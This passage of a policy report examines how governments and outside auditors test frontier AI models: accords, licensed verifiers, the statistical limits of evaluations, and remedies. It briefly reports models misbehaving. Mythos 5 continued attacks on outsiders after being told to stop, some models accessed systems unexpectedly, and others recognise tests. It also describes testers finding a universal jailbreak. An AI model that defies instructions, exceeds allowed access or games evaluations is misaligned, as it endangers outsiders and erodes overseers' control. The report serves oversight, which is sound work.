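| White House accord | An auditor that each company chooses | The company | The company and a committee of its board |
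| Licensed verifiers | Private organisations with a federal licence | The company | The company, with the commerce secretary able to suspend a model |

#### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, to add an outside check on the NSA director's decisions under Executive Order 14409. These centres are non-profit organisations that do long-term work for a government sponsor. The proposal names MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

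The best argument for these centres is that they have access to government secrets and don't need developers' money. Their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work, so no AI company is an important client. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon, and some have worked on AI and computer security for the agencies that are building the classified benchmark. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

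Under this plan, the Pentagon rather than the audited company pays the assessors. Because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, they would depend on the department whose official they were checking. This is a smaller problem than payment by a developer, since the Pentagon doesn't profit from a model's release, but the assessors might still hesitate to report that the NSA's threshold was badly set. A sponsor outside the Pentagon, such as the Commerce Department, would make them more independent.

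The proposal accepts that another assessor adds time and cost, but argues that the existing contracts make this manageable. This is convincing if the centres review the benchmark once, before any model arrives, but less so if they test every model, because their work would take up part of a period that can't exceed 30 days. They would also need to learn elicitation.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord on AI safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally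 binding" and its text allows that laws might follow.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met members of the president's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the timetable:

| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
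| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of a board committee to review compliance |

Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) quotes the White House as wanting controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The UK institute and Anthropic both reported this kind of failure in the summer of 2026.

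Oddly, the companies may hire auditors a month before the auditors have any minimum standards to check against. The companies will also write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee could meet in January with no audit to read.

Even so, the accord has advantages. It covers all five American developers in the earlier count of 2026 releases, and it needs no public money or new law. An auditor who works with a company all year can look at how it uses models internally, whereas government testers usually see a model only shortly before release. An auditor can also examine things no model test covers, such as whether managers listen to their safety staff.

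The obvious weakness is that each company picks and pays its own auditor and can choose a different one next year. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could check controls it helped design, or agree to leave the worst risks out of its review. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careful auditors need rules too, because otherwise careless ones will undercut them. Both writers sell audits and would gain from rules that excluded cheaper rivals, but the incentive they describe is real.

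Defenders can reply that companies have always paid for the audits of their accounts, and investors still rely on them. Brundage and colleagues draw a more cautious lesson from that history. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses, and another $27 million from consulting for it. Congress then tightened the rules, and a public board now inspects the auditors of listed companies, though it still finds some who complete checklists and miss larger problems. Payment by the client can therefore work tolerably well with strict rules and an inspector, but the accord has neither.

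Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies. The paper defines four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The paper recommends it as the minimum for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 adds more private information and covers the whole company. It is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers.
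- Levels 3 and 4 aim for much greater certainty, and at level 4 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

The paper also recommends that each finding expire when the facts behind it change, which would matter a great deal in this industry. Desai praises a new scheme that retests AI agents every quarter, but Anthropic alone released about three models a quarter in 2026, so an audit could be out of date for most of the time between tests. Krywko (2026) also reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

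Six companies also have to find auditors at the same time. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues could name only a few specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. General audit firms can check paperwork and computer security, but few can test whether a model would help build a weapon. The accord may therefore make it harder for governments to hire outside testers, since the companies can pay more.

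#### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom, an American non-profit, wants governments to license private organisations to assess AI. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government decides what counts as safe enough, competing verifiers test whether AI systems meet that standard, and developers only build the systems. In an earlier version, participation was voluntary for companies. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that companies taking part would get some legal immunity from claims over harm, and that Fathom backed a California bill of this kind, SB 813. Fathom now thinks verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks.

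The best argument for licensing outside verifiers is that they can pay market salaries and grow as fast as demand, which governments struggle to do, while the state keeps control of the standards. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for private auditors under public oversight.

Congress has a detailed version. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law under which the US centre's director would license the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The following month's U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte sponsored, gives the job to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. It would work as follows:

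1. The under secretary writes rules within 180 days and licenses verifiers that can show they have sound methods and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each "very large" developer hires a verifier within a year of the first suitable licence. The term covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.
3. The verifier gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the under secretary and the company at the same time.
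4. The company has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate.
5. The company publishes a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.
6. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that breaks these rules could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation.

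The company would still choose and pay its verifier, but the bill weakens the influence this gives it. The verifier would send its report to the company and the government at the same time, making it harder for the company to get a finding softened first. The verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and proposed an adequate fix. Losing its licence would be worse than losing one client, so it would have less reason to approve a dangerous model to please a company.

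That works best when a verifier has many clients. The thresholds are so high that perhaps half a dozen companies would qualify, and losing one could cost a verifier a large part of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that heavy dependence on a few big clients distorted the work of Enron's auditor.

The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over disasters caused by models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that result from their wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the risk of a billion-dollar claim. But the protection makes losing a licence the main penalty for careless work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

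Shared funding would better address the payment problem. Every developer would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the verifiers, so no company could reward a lenient one. Fathom reports that Anthropic's proposal, published in June, includes pooled funding and measures to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. A charge of only 0.1% of Anthropic's 2025 expenses would raise about $12.7 million, more than the US centre receives from Congress in a year.

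*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also discussed an industry body to test models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body could pool money and expertise, but the developers might control its standards.

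States are trying smaller versions. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom. Virginia ordered a study, due on 1 November 2026, of whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme and what it would cost (Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*). The Illinois legislature has passed a bill requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that the sponsors of California's SB 813 and a related bill agreed in June to make the two work together.

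None of this will relieve government testers soon. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act immediately, the rules could take six months, hiring verifiers another year, and the first reports six months more. At the 2026 pace, developers would release about 100 models in those two years. The Commerce Department would also need people who can judge a verifier's methods and repeat its tests when the results look doubtful. Most federal employees with that experience work at the US centre, and verifiers could offer them higher pay.

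## What the cases share and what limited tests can establish

In some of the cases so far, government testers overcame their limits with outside help, while in others they had to wait for a company or the White House to change its mind. Most cases involved several limits, and the table lists the most important one for each.

| Case | Main limit | What relieved it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Time | Two governments shared the work |
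| The US centre's yearly work, 2024 to 2026 | Money | A $10 million loan, which covered two years |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Time | More tests after the release |
| UK hacking tests with a low token cap | Computing | A cap 20 times as high |
| US reviews of American models, from June 2026 | Political control | Nothing by November |
| Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders, July 2026 | Access to training information | Anthropic's cooperation, in part |
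| New American models, September 2026 | Access to the models | Access resumed after 17 days |
| Zero Energy, 2026 | Staff | Help from SpecterOps |

Testers who run out of time before a model's release can often continue afterwards. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6 before its release, but by April it had put the public model through almost 300 sabotage scenarios. Those results came too late to inform Anthropic's decision to launch, but customers could still use them.

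More time does not make up for missing access. The institute published its study of Mythos 5's attacks twelve weeks after the incident and still could not confirm why the model behaved that way, because only Anthropic knew how it had trained the model.

A shortage of computing is harder to notice than a shortage of time. Testers who have only three days know that their test is shallow, but tests run with a low token cap still produce a full set of normal-looking scores. The UK institute learned how far its low cap had understated the newest models' abilities only when it reran the tests with a higher cap.

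Political control in Washington mainly changed who could read the results. It may not have made them less accurate.

Money was the main limit only at the US centre. The UK institute is much better funded but ran short of time, access and staff. A better-funded US centre would probably run into the same problems.

### What successes and failures prove

One success proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, provided that someone has read the transcript and ruled out cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, so it has the skill to attack a well-secured network that nobody is defending, at least from the starting position it had. This does not prove that it could beat a security team.

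A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the skill, the testers may have given it poor tools or too few tokens, or it may have been unlucky. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but can't show that it has no more.

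Statistics can measure only the role of luck in a test result. Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out only the values of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely, so the highest remaining value is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

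| Failures in a row | Highest true success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a model's true success rate were 26% per attempt, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in a test therefore cannot rule out a threat from an attacker who also makes only ten attempts. To show that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester would need about 585 failures in a row. That would cost about $50,000 per model on The Last Ones, at the institute's estimate of roughly $85 an attempt. The institute could afford this for a few important models, but it usually makes ten attempts.

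The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour. In 300 runs of the institute's simulated hacking exercises, Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. The true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 attempts in a million similar runs.

More attempts do not correct weak elicitation, because the formula describes the model only as the testers set it up. For example, the early version of o1 probably scored badly on one group of tasks because it had trouble with the testers' tools. A thousand more attempts with the same tools would have measured that low score more precisely, but the testers would have needed a better set-up to find out what the model could do.

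A model's failure on a test is still evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often the test would detect the ability. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in five has the ability. If a thorough test would detect it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has it from 20% to about 1%. If a hurried test would detect it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 17%. Testers rarely know their test's detection rate. In 2024, the AI Security Institute listed as an open question how often its quick automated tests would miss an ability that slower ones would find.

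Developers have a practical way to act without an upper bound: they treat a danger as real until they can rule it out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. This rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the company that creates the risk. But the company usually decides when to apply it, and the report found no established way to check such decisions before a release.

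### Changed models, short safeguard tests and untested risks

Testers often examine a slightly different version of a model from the one the public gets. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled within about a month, while the model's name stayed the same.

Safeguards can change even faster, as they did with GPT-5.5. In six hours, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round a model's refusals on many subjects. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly check the final version, according to Shakeel Hashim's article in Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might be strong, but concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He argued that no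 developer should make that decision alone. A second short test of the final version could have shown whether the same experts could again find a universal jailbreak in six hours.

Short tests of safeguards become less useful as the safeguards improve. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A six-hour test that would have exposed an older model will miss a weakness that takes 20 hours to find. If testers find nothing in a day, they have shown only that any weakness would take them more than a day to find. A thousand people who each spend three hours on the problem put in 3,000 hours in total, so they might find a weakness that the testers missed.

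The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the results of safeguard tests can also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they run and what tools the model has. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its experts usually tried each scenario only once. Two competent teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

Some risks get no test. Most published government results on models released in 2026 concern hacking, and Trump's executive order covers nothing else. A report that finds no hacking risk gives no information about biological risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially when testers have limited access or resources. Most of the tests in the table had such limits. Testers could make their results harder to misread by listing the areas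 they didn't test, as the two governments partly did in their 2024 reports.

### What limited tests can support

Comparisons between models are fairly reliable when testers treat the models equally. In September 2026 Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same hacking tasks. The success rate on medium-difficulty tasks was 30% for GPT-6 Astra and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and their averages on a separate set of longer attack scenarios were 59% and 27%. Both models' scores may have been too low, but a fault in the set-up would probably have affected both. A low token cap makes the comparison less fair because it limits the newer model more.

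Limited tests can also give early warning of a sudden improvement. A short test can easily miss an ability, but it is much less likely to show one that doesn't exist, as long as someone checks for cheating and for answers that the model saw in training. A big rise in scores therefore deserves a quick response, but an unchanged score is only weak evidence that models haven't improved. The test must also be hard enough that earlier models score well below the maximum, or it can't register a jump. These warnings reach ministers, as *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) shows in reporting that Burnham drew on the institute's measurements of how quickly models' hacking skills were growing.

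One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, however short the test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Finding vulnerabilities is probably the most useful thing a tester can do in three days, because the developer can start fixing them straight away.

Testers can also check a developer's claims with modest resources, as the US centre did with DeepSeek's results for V4. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government tester could check this by trying 200 attacks that OpenAI had never seen. If the model's true refusal rate for those attacks were also 91.5%, the tester's result would usually fall within four percentage points of it. A much lower result would suggest that the model had learned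 to resist OpenAI's own tests better than it resists new attacks.

### From a test score to a real danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance on tests before release and its usefulness or risk in the world. Tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. The UK institute found that low token caps have the opposite effect, making models look weaker than they are. Both errors can affect the same score, since a model may be better at the test than its score suggests while the test is easier than the real task.

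In biology, a real attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it remains difficult to judge how much material barriers still hold people back. In hacking, the main uncertainties are about defenders and safeguards. Estimating risk from a test score requires separate estimates of these factors, which a longer test of the same model would not provide.

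Reports of real attacks can help because they show what people do with the models. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence AI had assisted a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That fits the institute's warnings about hacking. But the attack on the department was still being investigated, and the count of AI-assisted attacks depends on investigators recognising that an attacker used AI.

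Burnham was also discussing a four-page letter that the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had sent the day before. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain".

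The letter is about methods for making AI safe, and testing is one of the main ways to find out whether those methods work. The institute benefits when ministers worry about AI, and a lack of evidence that safety methods will work isn't proof that they will fail. These points weaken the directors' forecast more than their narrower statement about the evidence, which is well supported. In the institute's own experiments, for example, Mythos 5 sometimes continued an attack on an outsider even after it was explicitly told not to.

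On the day the government published the letter, AISI published its *Technical primer* on how developers use AI to build AI. AISI warns that faster research could outpace testers' ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and try out protections. The problem already exists in hacking, as the quick defeat of Zero Energy showed. AISI also gives reasons progress might slow. Testers can use AI to build their tests faster too, although people would still have to check the tasks.

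### Three remedies

Governments could give testers more money, secure them more time and access, or send auditors to check the tests that developers run themselves.

| Limit | More money | More time and access | Audits of developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few staff to build tests | Eases it, after hiring | Adds to the workload | Eases it, since developers build the tests |
| Low token caps | Removes it | No effect | Reveals developers' low caps |
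| Short testing windows | Helps a little | Removes it | Eases it, since auditors can work all year |
| No information about training | No effect | Removes it, if developers agree or the law requires it | Eases it, if auditors may see it |
| Unpublished results | No effect | No effect | Eases it only if auditors must publish |
| Models that recognise tests | Helps a little | Helps, through access to a model's internals | No direct effect |
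| Failures that set no upper bound | Narrows the doubt about luck | Narrows the doubt about elicitation | Shows how hard the developer tried |

#### More money

Of the eight cases at the start of this section, more money would clearly have helped in three: the US centre's yearly work, the low token caps and Zero Energy. It would pay for several teams to build ranges at once, so that a hard one is always ready. For the US centre it would pay for almost everything, since it has a few dozen posts at most. More staff would also have helped when testing windows were short, because they could have run more tests at the same time.

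Britain is already planning to spend more. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It does not give the institute's share, and the sum may include the money announced in October. Extra funding would not close the pay gap with the developers, and it would not have restored the institute's access in September, explained Mythos 5's behaviour or persuaded the White House to let the US centre publish.

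#### More time and access

More time or access would have eased the limits on testing in four other cases: the joint tests of 2024, Opus 4.6, the July investigation and the models withheld in September. Access to the final safeguards would also have answered the question about GPT-5.5, with little burden on OpenAI.

Longer windows need more staff, though. If every American model got the four weeks that the European code recommends for most tests of serious risks, an average of 2.8 tests would run at once, twice as many as with two-week windows. The US centre could not sustain that on its present budget, and a longer wait might delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. Governments could limit the staffing and delays by reserving four-week windows for models that make a large jump in capability, but testers would first need a quick test to find those models.

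Developers may also refuse to share their models. Burnham has offered companies the institute's services, but they can decline. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says Britain lacks, among other things, the power to demand models, independent checks on safety claims and the power to stop a dangerous model. A British law requiring companies to share models would help the institute when a company simply prefers not to. It would work less well in a dispute like September's, when American companies would have had to choose between British law and a request from their own government. They might respond by delaying the release in Britain.

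#### Audits of developers' own tests

Developers have the unreleased model, its training records, skilled staff and far more computing than any government tester. An auditor could use a developer's tests without repeating them. The auditor would ask which version the company tested, how many tokens and attempts it allowed, how many transcripts people read, and which results it left out. Asking these questions takes few resources, and the answers are often not public. For example, most published scores don't include the token budget.

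The prospect of an outside check may improve a company's own work. Anthropic found its fourth incident only while preparing material for METR. This is only one case, but it shows how a second look can catch an honest mistake.

Audits would be most useful for routine releases that government testers have no time to examine and for models that a company uses only internally. They would also help when a foreign government blocks the UK institute, as long as the auditor's access does not depend on that government.

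An auditor who relies on a developer's tests will miss whatever those tests miss. A company can run weak tests carefully and report them truthfully, and only someone who knows how to draw out more of the model's abilities will notice. Developers also lack the secret knowledge about weapons that some tests require. Governments would still have to run some tests themselves, including repeats of the developer's most important ones with secret tasks, and employ people who can tell a strong test from a weak one. Even with better tests, the company would still decide whether to release a model unless governments take the power to stop it.
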